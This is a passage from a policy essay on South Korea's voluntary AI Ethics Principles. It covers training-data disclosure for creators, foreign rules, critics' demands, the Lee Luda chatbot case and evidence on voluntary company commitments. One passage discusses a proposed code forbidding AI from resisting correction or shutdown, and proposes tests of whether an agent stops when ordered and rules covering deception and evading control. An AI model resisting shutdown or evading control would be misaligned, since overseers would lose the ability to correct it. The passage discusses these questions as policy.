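Since the beginning of 2026, companies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have asked Kyobo, a large bookshop chain, to sell them single copies of many Korean titles. Kyobo suspected that the books might be for AI training and refused. Other online bookshops received similar enquiries, which did not lead to sales. As 천 points out, the same buyers may have bought the books elsewhere, and nobody can tell how many Korean books foreign AI companies already hold.

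The Korean Publishers Association is surveying bookshops, distributors and publishers about suspicious bulk orders. Another publishers' body, 한국출판인회의, has appealed for fair payment for publications used in training, and publishers, authors and translators have been signing the appeal since 15 October. 천 similarly argues that the price of a book pays for owning and reading it, and does not automatically include the right to train a commercial model on it.

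News organisations have a slightly different problem, because they often have a contract with the company. In January 2025 three South Korean broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued the internet company Naver, alleging that it had trained its AI on their news without permission. Naver had carried their news on its portal for years. A publisher in that position knows the company has its articles and needs to know what the company did with them. The Annex's phrase about how providers use protected material would help if companies took it seriously.

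Disclosing training data would not by itself get copyright holders paid. ZDNet Korea's *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록* (2026) reports on a copyright forum in Seoul on 12 November, where Steven Tepp, a former lawyer at the US Copyright Office, described two American rulings. In the Anthropic case, the court held that training on lawfully obtained works could be fair use, which requires no permission, but that obtaining pirated copies was infringement. In a case against Meta, the court took seriously the risk that AI would flood the market with similar content and reduce authors' income, but it ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough evidence of harm.

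If a South Korean court followed the first ruling, the novelist might learn that the company had used her stories and still have no right to payment. That gives some support to Kim's view that the law should come first. But there is also an argument for disclosure first. The writers who sued Meta lost for lack of evidence, and evidence of harm is hard to collect without knowing which works a model was trained on. Parliament would also find it hard to set a fair payment if only the developers knew what they had used.

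Tepp also said that big AI companies already had contracts with publishers, while individual writers, photographers and composers had little chance of being paid. In the example, the newspapers are among the publishers with contracts, and the novelist is one of the individual writers. She would gain the most from disclosure but would get the least help from a general description of the data.

### South Korean law and proposals

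Kim was right that the law on training data is unsettled, but Article 34 of the AI Basic Act already covers part of the subject. Companies that provide high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining its results. The explanation must include an outline of the training data, as far as that is technically feasible. This is meant to help people understand decisions about them, such as a rejected job application. It would not help the novelist, because the article does not mention copyright and an ordinary chatbot is not high-impact AI.

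The Copyright Act has a general exception for fair use but none specifically for AI training. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism has run a working group on AI and copyright since 2023, and the group has published guides on fair use, registration and avoiding disputes. According to ZDNet Korea, the ministry was still studying legal reform in November 2026. Choi Young-jin, who is in charge of copyright policy at the ministry, said it was looking for a reasonable balance between promoting AI and protecting creators.

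The ministry's most developed plan is a website where AI companies can look up who owns a work, on what terms they may use it, and whether the owner accepts AI training. Companies now have to ask authors, publishers and collecting societies one by one. The ministry aims to finish the site by the end of 2026, beginning with text and music, and later to let companies obtain licences through it. Park Hyun-sung, a director at the ministry, said developers would get predictable access to data, and rights holders would have more control and a better chance of payment.

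This would be useful for future training, because the Seoul company could find out whether the novelist wanted a fee for her stories, or did not want them used, before it copied them. But she would still have no way to learn what the company had already copied, or whether it had checked the website first.

A second plan would require anyone who applies to register a copyright to state whether they used AI and for which parts of the work, since South Korea protects only the human contribution. The ministry hopes to change the rules by early 2027. Under the new rules, the novelist would have to tell the state how she had used AI in her stories, even though the company could use those stories in its AI without informing her.

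The clearest proposal in parliament favours developers. On 26 June, Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party and nine other members introduced a bill that would add to the AI Basic Act the principle that companies may use non-personal data for training. 안 describes it as an attempt to fill a gap left by privacy law. None of the nine bills in 안's survey requires developers to disclose what they trained on. The amendment that the Science Ministry announced in October also makes data easier to find by creating a legal basis for a single service showing where public and private data are held, according to Newspim.

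Any disclosure duty would more likely come through an amendment than a new statute, because the National AI Strategy Committee told ministries in November to revise existing laws first. Kim feared that the role in the Annex would push the law towards disclosure. There is no sign of this yet, but that is weak evidence because the principles are only a few months old. A member of parliament who wanted such a duty would also find little to copy in the Annex, which does not define a source, a recipient or a deadline.

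### Japan's voluntary code

Japan's government also adopted a voluntary code, which is more detailed than South Korea's principles. Brinsa's *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (2026) dates the final version to 25 August, one day after South Korea announced its principles. The code applies to companies that develop or provide generative AI, including foreign companies that serve Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026).

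Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports that, under the code, companies should disclose how they collect training data and, under certain conditions, respond to enquiries. A rights holder can ask about an individual web address, as the novelist would want to do. The code also covers crawlers. A website owner who knows a crawler's name can refuse it permission, which matters because removing a story from a finished model is very difficult.

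The government began accepting companies' filings on 26 October. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社* that five companies filed on the first day, including Google and SB Intuitions. Two of the five, Google and ABEJA, stated that they would not answer rights holders' questions about individual addresses. Officials do not review the filings, but anyone can read them through a public list.

So a company can take part in the Japanese code and openly refuse the part that would help an individual creator most. Critics had expected something like this. In August, *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, complained that the rules had been gutted and lacked legal force or penalties. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (V, 2026) found the Japanese public sceptical for the same reason. The code does at least put refusals on record,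 so the novelist would know which companies had refused.

Japan may not keep all of its AI rules voluntary. Nippon.com reported on 27 November 2026 that the country is to add penalties to its AI law (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*). These penalties would not automatically apply to the code on training data.

### Binding rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train them. These models can do many different tasks, and they include most large language models. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

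The European Commission has issued a form for the summary. For scraped web pages, the company names its crawlers, says when they collected the data, and lists the top 10% of websites by amount of content it took. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. For licensed material, the company states that it has licences and what kind of content they cover, such as text or images. It does not have to name the licensors or list individual works, partly to protect trade secrets.

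If the Seoul company offered its model in the EU, it would therefore have to list 50,000 of its 500,000 websites, or only 1,000 if it were small enough. The list would include large news sites and forums, but almost certainly not the novelist's 40 stories.

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, has applied since January 2026. Developers of generative AI available to people in the state must post a description of their training data on their websites. The description must include the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how much data they contain, whether any of it is protected by copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law exempts a few uses, such as national defence, but has no general exception for trade secrets, which is why xAI went to court. However, the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer can often describe its data without revealing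 much.

| | South Korea's AI Ethics Principles | Japan's code | EU's AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who should disclose** | Providers that use protected material | Generative AI companies, including foreign ones that serve Japan | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of generative AI available in California |
| **How much detail** | "Necessary" information, such as source and manner of use | How they collect data; answers to some enquiries about web addresses | Main types of data, crawlers and the largest scraped websites | High-level summary of the datasets |
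| **Protection for secrets** | Providers consider trade secrets when they give information | Companies can decline individual enquiries | No need to name licensors or individual works | No general exception |
| **Penalty** | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself; the state might sue under its unfair competition law |
| **What the novelist would learn** | Perhaps only that the company used web pages | Whether it used her site, if it agrees to answer | Probably nothing about her site | That the data included copyrighted web pages |

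The EU has the strongest penalty by far, and its rule weakens Kakao's argument about competitiveness. Any South Korean company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, which its rivals can read. Disclosing the same facts at home would do it little further harm. The argument still holds for companies that sell only in South Korea, and for details that the EU does not require.

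The bottom row of the table is discouraging for individual creators. Public summaries help large publishers, journalists and researchers, who want to know what kinds of material a model depends on, but someone with one small website needs to know whether that site was used.

### Answering one creator at a time

The Japanese idea of individual enquiries could meet much of Kakao's objection, if companies accepted it. The novelist would give the Seoul company her web address and prove that she owned the site, and the company would tell her whether her site was in its training data. A rival would learn nothing about the other 499,999 websites. Without the proof of ownership, a rival could send in thousands of addresses and reconstruct the list.

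A list of 300 million web addresses would cost little to store, since it takes up about 30 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick. A company that is supposed to keep records of its main decisions has good reason to keep one. Searching by address would miss copies of her stories that other people had posted elsewhere, so a thorough search would also have to look for the text.

This service would not address the first of Kim's reasons, because a yes gives the novelist grounds to complain or sue, which the company wants to avoid. The refusals in Japan suggest that some large developers will not offer it voluntarily, whatever their reasons. The United States may consider a compulsory version. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) lists the TRAIN Act among the bills before Congress. Under the act, copyright holders who believe in good faith that a developer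 used their work could obtain a subpoena, a legal order to hand over the relevant training records.

South Korea could try the voluntary version without changing the AI Ethics Principles. The Science Ministry planned to publish its explanatory guide, with concrete cases, in the second half of 2026. The guide could define a source as a named website or publication and recommend that companies answer creators who ask about their own work. In return, Kakao could reasonably ask for proof that the person asking owns the work and a clear statement that prices and the composition of the training data may stay secret.

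## What do critics say is missing?

Kakao objected to something the drafters had included, while most other critics objected to omissions. The main record of the critics' demands is newspaper coverage of the 14 August debate and the 24 August announcement, so some critics may have asked for more in written comments.

### Codes for each industry

In Lee's article for The Korea Times, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University noted the lack of sanctions but did not ask for any. Choi supposed that the government wanted to guide society by showing what it considers important, and wanted the private sector to do more work on "concrete codes of conduct for individual services".

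There is a good case for this, because the same principle can mean different things for different products. For example, to follow the statement on guarding against over-reliance, a maths tutoring app could wait until a pupil has tried a problem before showing the solution, and software that reads X-rays could have the doctor record an opinion before showing its result. A designer would be unlikely to think of either measure from the statement alone, and no national text could list such measures for every product.

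The government largely agrees. In the introduction to the Annex, it describes the roles as common to many fields and leaves the details to later guidelines from ministries and others. According to 김, Lee Jin-soo of the Science Ministry told the August debate that the work did not end with adopting the principles and that practice mattered. The remaining disagreement is mostly over who should write the codes. Choi looked to industry to write them because it knows its own products best, but a company that writes its own code can leave out whatever would be expensive.

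Two documents from the autumn come close to what Choi had in mind. ZDNet Korea's *"AI 에이전트 확산 대응"…카카오, 윤리 원칙·이행 가이드 공개* (2026) reports that on 15 October Kakao announced AI ethics principles, called Spirit, and a guide to carrying them out, called Norma. The principles apply to Kakao's AI services from planning to operation, and Kakao said it was responding to the spread of autonomous agents. Kakao may have drawn on the national text, but its announcement came only seven weeks after the government's, so it had probably begun the work earlier.

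The other document is a design standard for public services, which the Interior Ministry presented on 24 November. Under it, an AI service first tells people what its role is and what it can help with. People then decide whether to provide information, and confirm important matters themselves (ZDNet Korea's *AI가 안내하고 국민이 선택한다* (2026)). This is much easier to apply than a general statement about supporting human judgement, because a designer can open the service and see whether the explanation comes before the first request for personal data.

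Some commentators were happier with the text. The Electronic Times, in an August editorial, called it more than a "model answer" and praised the government for respecting the private sector's autonomy. Its argument is a reasonable defence of having national principles, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know how to apply them. Cho (2026), in the Financial News column *Gangnam Perspective*, noted that industry had been very wary of the principles, but found them "softer than they may seem".

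### Rights for affected people

The civic groups wanted the government to treat affected people as holders of rights, not just as people who need protection. Suppose a city replaces its telephone helpline with a voice assistant that cannot understand a man with a speech impairment. If the city only has to protect him, it should try to consider people like him when designing the service, but if he has a right to use the service, he can demand another way to reach the city and complain to someone if it refuses.

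Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy asked for rights to notice, participation, objection and remedy. Lee also wanted companies to have an internal audit system that could assess the social effects of their AI independently and objectively.

Lee argued that ethics principles exist to deal with matters the law does not cover. The ministry stresses that the principles are not law, partly to reassure companies. But this also supports Lee's argument, because if the principles impose no penalties, the drafters could recommend more than parliament would be willing to require.

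The demand for audits is a good example. A team that has spent a year on a product wants to launch it, so it is badly placed to judge whether the product will harm anyone. An auditor who reports to the company's board has less reason to overlook a problem, though the company would still pay the auditor's salary. A firm with six employees could not afford an auditor, but the drafters could have recommended audits for large companies only. That would have fit their own statement that actors with more influence should carry more responsibility. A voluntary text can reasonably ask for audits, since the commitment that six American companies signed at the White House includes outside audits.

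Hong Yoon-hee of Muui, which works on disability issues, thought the draft went further than before in treating disabled people and minorities as citizens with rights. But Hong found 포용성, the draft's word for inclusiveness, condescending. Hong proposed replacing it with 포함성, a plainer word for being included, or naming accessibility (접근성) in the principle.

Naming accessibility would have made more practical difference because it is easier to test. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a blind person can book a train ticket with a product, while people may never agree on whether the product is inclusive. There was also a legal reason to name it, since accessibility is the only one of the three subjects in Shin & Kim's description of Article 27 that has no principle of its own.

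Civic speakers also asked for better data. Companies have little commercial reason to record thousands of hours of speech from people with speech impairments, so voice assistants often misunderstand them. The speakers wanted the government to classify such data as public-interest data and support its collection and use. This would address a cause of the man's problem, whereas notice and a complaints procedure would help him only after the assistant had failed. The government would need to be careful, because disability information is sensitive and some people would not want to share it.

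Yoon Myung, secretary general of Consumers Korea, said the principles must not remain a declaration. Yoon proposed that government, companies and consumers work out together how to apply them in each field. Choi had asked for something similar, but Yoon's version would give consumers a say in the codes, making it harder for companies to leave out the expensive parts.

At the debate, Lee Jin-soo replied for the ministry that AI ethics was not a problem for particular companies alone and that everyone involved should work on it together. Responsibility for many harms is shared. If someone uses an image generator to humiliate a classmate, the developer is not the only one at fault. But Lee's reply does not really address the civic groups' criticism, because a right is useful only if a particular person or organisation has to respect it. The man with the speech impairment, for example, needs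 to know whom to contact.

The campaign has continued since the government approved the text. In October, the Digital Justice Network's *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* (2026) invited people to a forum in Seoul on 6 November. A coalition of civic groups had organised the forum after a series of workshops. They wanted to put affected people's rights at the centre of AI, so that industry and policymakers would not decide its direction alone. They planned one discussion on accountability and another on publicness, a heading from the 2020 Standards that the drafters dropped.

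### Help for small firms

Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI Software Industry Association (KOSA) made the most practical criticism, on behalf of small firms without ethics staff. Kim said companies mostly want to know whether the rules cover their service and how the rules will affect it, and seldom ask what a particular legal provision means.

A start-up with six employees might sell dental clinics a chatbot for booking appointments and use an AI tool to write its code. It would then be both a provider and a user, so the Annex would give it 77 roles. Some would clearly matter to it, such as telling patients that they are talking to an AI and collecting no more health information than a booking requires, but others hardly would, such as checking for misuse that could harm society on a large scale. Someone at the start-up would have to read the whole list to find out which ones matter.

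An adviser who knew the principles could probably sort the list in a short phone call, so KOSA had good reason to ask for an online advice channel as well as a detailed guide.

The advice channel has a precedent. In May 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission issued *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표* (2021), a privacy self-checklist for developers and operators of AI. The commission included both legal obligations and recommendations, and referred anyone with questions to an existing privacy centre, reachable online or by dialling 118. The Science Ministry could do much the same for the AI Ethics Principles without creating a new agency.

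Another checklist might make things harder for the start-up, because it already has several to choose from. It could use the privacy list or the self-checklists that the Science Ministry and KISDI published in 2023, one of which is for chatbots. The Korea Times' *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* (2024) describes another, from the industry ministry's Korea Agency for Technology and Standards. This one is for developers, providers and users of AI services, and covers everything from data collection to delivery. Its ten headings include privacy and transparency, which the principles also cover, and convenience, which they do not.

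The dental start-up could reasonably use all of these lists, but it would then answer several questions more than once. A new checklist would help most if the ministry also explained which of the old ones the start-up could now ignore. This is a further reason to offer advice, since a firm cannot learn from any one list which of them to use.

The government has promised a guide and a checklist, which meets part of KOSA's request. The press reports of the debate mention no reply about the advice channel.

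### How the final text compares

The table below compares the critics' demands with the approved text. "Annex only" means that none of the 20 statements under the principles contains the point. The critics were responding to an earlier draft, so a match does not show that the drafters changed the text because of them.

| Demand | Who made it | Result | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | People's Solidarity | In a principle | AI actors tell stakeholders when they use AI |
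| **Participation** | People's Solidarity | In a principle, partly | A right to join discussions about AI, but not to take part in a particular decision |
| **Objection** | People's Solidarity | Annex only | Explanations that help people object or ask for a review |
| **Remedy** | People's Solidarity | In a principle | AI actors see that victims get an effective remedy |
| **Independent audit inside companies** | People's Solidarity | Absent | – |
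| **Naming accessibility** | Muui | Annex only | The word is a label in the Annex; the principle refers to people's ability to "access" AI |
| **Replacing the word for inclusiveness** | Muui | Absent | The heading keeps 포용성 |
| **Public-interest data on disabled people and minorities** | Civic speakers | Absent | The Annex describes the gaps in data but gives nobody the task of filling them |
| **Joint work on each field** | Consumers Korea | Annex only | Government creates ways for stakeholders to discuss standards |
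| **Concrete codes** | Choi | Annex only | Ministries and others may write detailed guidelines |
| **Detailed guide** | KOSA | Annex only, partly | A short explanation of each statement, and the promise of a self-checklist |
| **Advice channel** | KOSA | Absent | – |

Three of the twelve demands are at least partly in a principle, five are only in the Annex and four are absent. People's Solidarity did best, with three of its five demands at least partly in a principle. On participation, the human dignity value is closer than the principle to what Lee Ji-eun wanted, because it states that anyone can take part in joint decisions about how to make and use AI. However, no role in the Annex puts this into practice.

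The right to object is weaker than it looks in the table because no one has to consider the objection, as in the example of the refused loan. The man who cannot use the city's voice assistant might get a clear explanation of why it fails to understand him but still have no other way to reach the city.

Three of the four missing demands would have required someone to take on a new job as an auditor, adviser or data collector. The drafters may have left these out because each would need money and staff. Changing the word for inclusiveness would have cost almost nothing, so they presumably preferred the original.

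### The promised follow-up

The ministry has promised an explanatory guide by the end of 2026 and self-checklists for companies. The checklists are to be specific to each sector, which should make them more useful to a firm like the dental start-up. The ministry has also promised ethics textbooks for different groups of people, 최 reports, and plans to promote AI ethics education in schools, according to 김.

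By early December 2026, press coverage of the principles had not reported the release of the guide, the checklists or the textbooks. The guide was not due until the end of the month, and the reports give no date for the other two. The ministry may also have published something without attracting attention.

The guide matters to the civic groups as well as to industry. The groups had asked the ministry to set out access, participation, objection and remedies in both the principles and the guide, so the ministry can still use the guide to address what the table lists as missing. For example, the guide could recommend that a company name a contact person for complaints and answer within 14 days, or explain how to test a product with disabled customers. The ministry could do both without changing the principles.

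But a guide could not replace an independent auditor. It would also be a poor substitute for an advice channel, because however many cases the ministry includes, some firms' products will resemble none of them.

### Later calls for more

In *AI 만든 이들의 '위험 경고'…한국형 행동강령 논의할 때*, a column published on 15 September 2026, the iNews24 reporter An Se-jun called for a Korean code of conduct for AI. An accepted that the principles set the right general direction, but thought it was not enough for each company to have its own standards, and wanted government, industry and academia to discuss what an AI should and should not do.

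An's code would describe the behaviour of the AI itself, whereas the codes Choi asked for would guide the people who run a service. An's example was a draft from Microsoft, under which an AI must not resist when people correct it or shut it down, and must communicate in ways people can understand. All 20 statements in the AI Ethics Principles, by contrast, are about what people and organisations should do.

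One advantage of a code of this kind is that outsiders could test whether AI systems follow it. An evaluator could give an AI agent a long task, order it to stop halfway and see whether it did. The code could also cover deception and evading control, which the Annex's roles for developers leave out. The main difficulty is that many people in South Korea use foreign models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unless their developers agreed to follow the code, it would cover only part of the AI that South Koreans use.

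The other call followed a scandal over cheating with AI in the national university entrance exam. In Pressian's *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해* (2026), an interview published on 4 December, Jeon Chang-bae said the government should set up a national AI ethics committee under the prime minister's office to take overall charge of the subject. Jeon, who chairs the International AI Ethics Association, a South Korean non-profit, said the authorities had been warned about devices such as smart glasses but had produced countermeasures only a week before the exam.

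Jeon recommended starting with voluntary guidelines, because they let companies and users think about risks in advance, and using the law where guidelines were not enough. For example, the state could ban people who cheat with AI from the exam for ten years, or require smart glasses to light up or make a sound when switched on. The association had helped write two voluntary texts since August, a charter on AI and children's rights and a guideline for schools in North Jeolla province.

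Jeon also said South Korea has almost no AI regulation. This is an exaggeration, since the AI Basic Act has been in force since January. The complaint that the Act's penalties are light is easier to defend.

The exam scandal illustrates the limits of voluntary principles. Principles without penalties will not stop a student who is willing to break exam rules. According to Jeon, officials already knew about the danger and acted too late, so another statement of values would probably not have helped them. A committee with the power to make the education authorities respond to the warnings might have helped. Without that power, it would be another advisory body alongside the National AI Strategy Committee.

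## Do voluntary AI principles change what companies do?

When the government announced the AI Ethics Principles, an unnamed industry official told Lee of The Korea Times that "these are things that we obviously need to do anyway". The official thought the industry generally saw the principles as a framework with little practical effect.

The principles may be redundant because companies already do what they recommend, or they may be so general that almost any company can believe it follows them. For example, two companies could both truthfully report that they check a model for bias, even if one compares error rates for men and women over 50,000 test cases and the other asks an engineer to read 20 answers.

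Supporting the first reading would require evidence of what companies were doing before August 2026. Ruling out the second would require a way for outsiders to identify a company that falls short. The official may also have meant only that companies need to do these things, not that they do them.

### The chatbot Lee Luda

In December 2020, the same month the government presented the 2020 Standards, a start-up called Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, or Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it within a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Park and colleagues explain that the chatbot picked whole sentences from a database of real conversations by women in their twenties, rather than composing its own replies.

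Users soon complained of racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and the chatbot also disclosed personal data. Scatter Lab suspended the service and later scrapped the model. It had collected the conversations, which came from the messaging app KakaoTalk, through two of its other apps, Textat and Science of Love (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*).

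The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, began investigating Scatter Lab in January 2021. South Korean law let companies use data without consent for scientific research if they first hid the identities of the people it came from. The commission decided that Scatter Lab had not hidden those identities well enough, and that releasing people's sentences through a chatbot was not scientific research. On 28 April it found eight violations of the privacy law, imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about US$92,900) and ordered the company to correct its practices. The commission had never before punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

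The users' lawsuit took much longer. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that a Seoul court ruled for them on 12 June 2025, finding that the company had used about 9.4 billion lines of chat from around 600,000 people without clear consent. The court awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, and the case then went to appeal. If each plaintiff received the maximum, awards to 259 of them would exceed the regulator's penalties.

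The 2020 Standards could hardly have prevented any of this, because Scatter Lab was already using the conversations in February 2020, ten months before the government presented the Standards. So the scandal was not a fair test of voluntary principles, but it did show that they lack legal force when something goes wrong. In January 2021, civic groups argued that ethical conduct "should not rely on goodwill" and called for clear legal norms, according to The Asia Business Daily. Events supported them on privacy, where the company paid because a statute already existed.

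All eight violations concerned personal data, so the penalties did not cover the discriminatory remarks that had caused much of the outcry. Scatter Lab addressed those itself. In early 2022 it announced ethics principles and a policy on abusive responses, and during tests of a new version it added a model to detect abuse. Park and colleagues report that 99.78% of the test version's output was non-toxic on average. If that means 22 toxic replies in every 10,000, then 750,000 users who each received 100 replies would get 165,000 toxic ones in total.

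In June 2022, Scatter Lab presented a draft ethics checklist for its chatbot at a forum held by the Science Ministry, KISDI and a telecommunications standards association. The company intended to follow the checklist voluntarily, according to Cha in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*. Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda 2.0 that October. The official self-checklist for chatbots followed in 2023.

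Scatter Lab therefore did change its conduct, partly through voluntary rules. But it wrote them after weeks of bad press, the loss of its product and a fine, any of which might have been enough to make it change. The law also affected the design of the new version, which composes its own replies. Park and colleagues think this makes it more likely to count as scientific research under the privacy law.

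### What Korean companies have published

Several large companies have published their own AI principles, two of them before the 2020 Standards. Kakao announced an ethics charter for its algorithms in January 2018, the first in the South Korean industry, and Samsung Electronics followed in 2019. In February 2021, Naver published principles it had written with a policy group at Seoul National University. SK Telecom announced seven values that May and turned them into a checklist for every stage of a product's life.

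Park and colleagues see the similarity between company rules and official guidance as a sign of the government's influence. The dates support this for some companies, but Kakao and Samsung cannot have copied the 2020 Standards because their rules came first. The companies and the government may also have borrowed from the same foreign texts.

LG has a closer connection to the AI Ethics Principles. It published its own principles on 24 August 2022, exactly four years before the government announced the national ones. Bae Kyung-hoon, now the science minister, was then head of LG AI Research. LG (2022) listed respect for people, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency, which all have close counterparts among the seven national principles. It also stressed that its principles were not regulation that would harm researchers' freedom. Bae's ministry gave companies a similar reassurance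 in 2026.

LG set up a task force to train staff and look for ethical problems at the research stage. It planned a working group of ten affiliates and more detailed guidelines for different kinds of AI by 2023. The industry official's remark is plausible for a company like this, at least as far as the headings go. It is less likely to be true of a start-up with six employees and no ethics staff.

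Outsiders can check very little of what companies do to follow their principles. LG's task force is internal, and so is the Technology Ethics Committee that Kakao created to review its services. Naver has been more open. It published a report on its principles in 2021 and another in December 2022, with case studies of how it applied them to particular products. The case studies are useful to other companies, but Naver chose them and is unlikely to have included any in which it ignored its principles. The AI Safety Institute's tests of Kakao's Kanana model are better evidence because a public body ran them, but they covered the safety of one model, not whether Kakao followed its principles.

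There seems to be no published survey of how many South Korean firms used the 2020 Standards or the checklists based on them. This is a serious gap, because the government replaced the Standards without public data on how widely companies had followed them. A survey could be simple. In October 2024, Japan's communications ministry sent an online questionnaire to members of three industry associations, asking how well their organisations knew its voluntary AI guidelines and what they did with them. It sought only about 50 replies. Members of an AI association probably know such guidelines better than most firms do, so the results would overstate general awareness, but repeating the survey every year could still show a change.

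장, 노 and colleagues at South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute report that, in a global survey by Accenture and Stanford University, companies' measures were strongest on privacy and data governance, while transparency and fairness needed more work. Privacy is also the area in which many countries have had binding law the longest. This link between binding law and stronger measures fits the Lee Luda case, but it is only a correlation, and the survey is a rough guide based on companies' descriptions of themselves.

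### Promises to the White House

Foreign evidence is better because researchers have scored individual companies on promises each made in its own name. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

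The average score was 53%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 25, and Apple lowest with four, though Apple had had only five months. The averages varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **Marking AI-made sound and images** | 92% | Companies that made no such models got full marks; the eight that did averaged 84% |
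| **Rewarding outsiders who report faults** | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| **Protecting model weights from theft** | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The body of the paper gives 22.9% for this commitment, but the 17% in its abstract fits the individual scores better. Only five companies scored above zero, none of them higher than 66.7%, so the average cannot have exceeded 21%.)

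A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have acted, since it has good reason to keep some details of its security private. Readers also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments caused anything without knowing what each company would have done if it had never signed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but as the industry official's point suggests, they would probably have done so anyway because it helps to sell the models.

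In the study, two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". If two people who have studied the same documents cannot agree on whether a company kept its promise, it is hard to show that the company broke it. The Korean statements on supporting human judgement and sharing "necessary information" would be hard to assess for the same reason.

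### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, South Korea and Britain hosted an AI summit in Seoul at which companies promised to manage the most severe risks of their models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, and the number later grew to 20. By the next summit, in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would test its models, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that level.

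This promise was unusually easy to check, since a company has either published a framework or not. Twelve of the 20 companies published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having failed to honour the commitment. But according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, only six of the eight had published nothing of the kind. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

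The deadline may have encouraged companies to write frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. But new laws in the European Union and California also gave them a reason to write one, so the timing is only weak evidence of the deadline's effect. The deadline made little difference to some companies. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in June 2026, more than a year late.

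Companies can also publish weak frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Naver was second from last with 10%.

These low scores are less damning because the standard is very demanding for a young industry. But a company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by copying their competitors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The Annex to the AI Ethics Principles uses "where necessary" similarly.

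Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a careful company that writes little may score lower than a careless one with well-written policies. In one of their examples, xAI's draft framework set limits on how capable a model could be in certain areas. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results in cybersecurity tests exceeded those limits. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing such results. Outsiders noticed both problems because xAI had made specific commitments, whereas a draft that promised only "appropriate" limits would have given them no threshold to compare with the test results.

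Other companies have since retreated from firmer promises. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made the pledge depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

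The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the grades reflect its reviewers' judgement. The changes to the pledges are easier to verify because the companies published both the old and the new versions. These changes also suggest that better drafting cannot stop a company from withdrawing a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive.

Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research did not sign the safety commitments, but they joined Naver, Samsung and several foreign companies in a separate Seoul business pledge on 22 May 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* reports that the signatories promised to work with AI safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content. Nobody appears to have assessed whether they kept these promises. The second would now be hard to assess fairly because the AI Basic Act has required labels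 on AI-generated content since January 2026, so a company that labels its images may just be obeying the law.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

Principles might also change what individual engineers do when nobody is checking. The best-known experiment on this predates the spread of generative AI. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 difficult situations at an imaginary company. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, and showed them a short version. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

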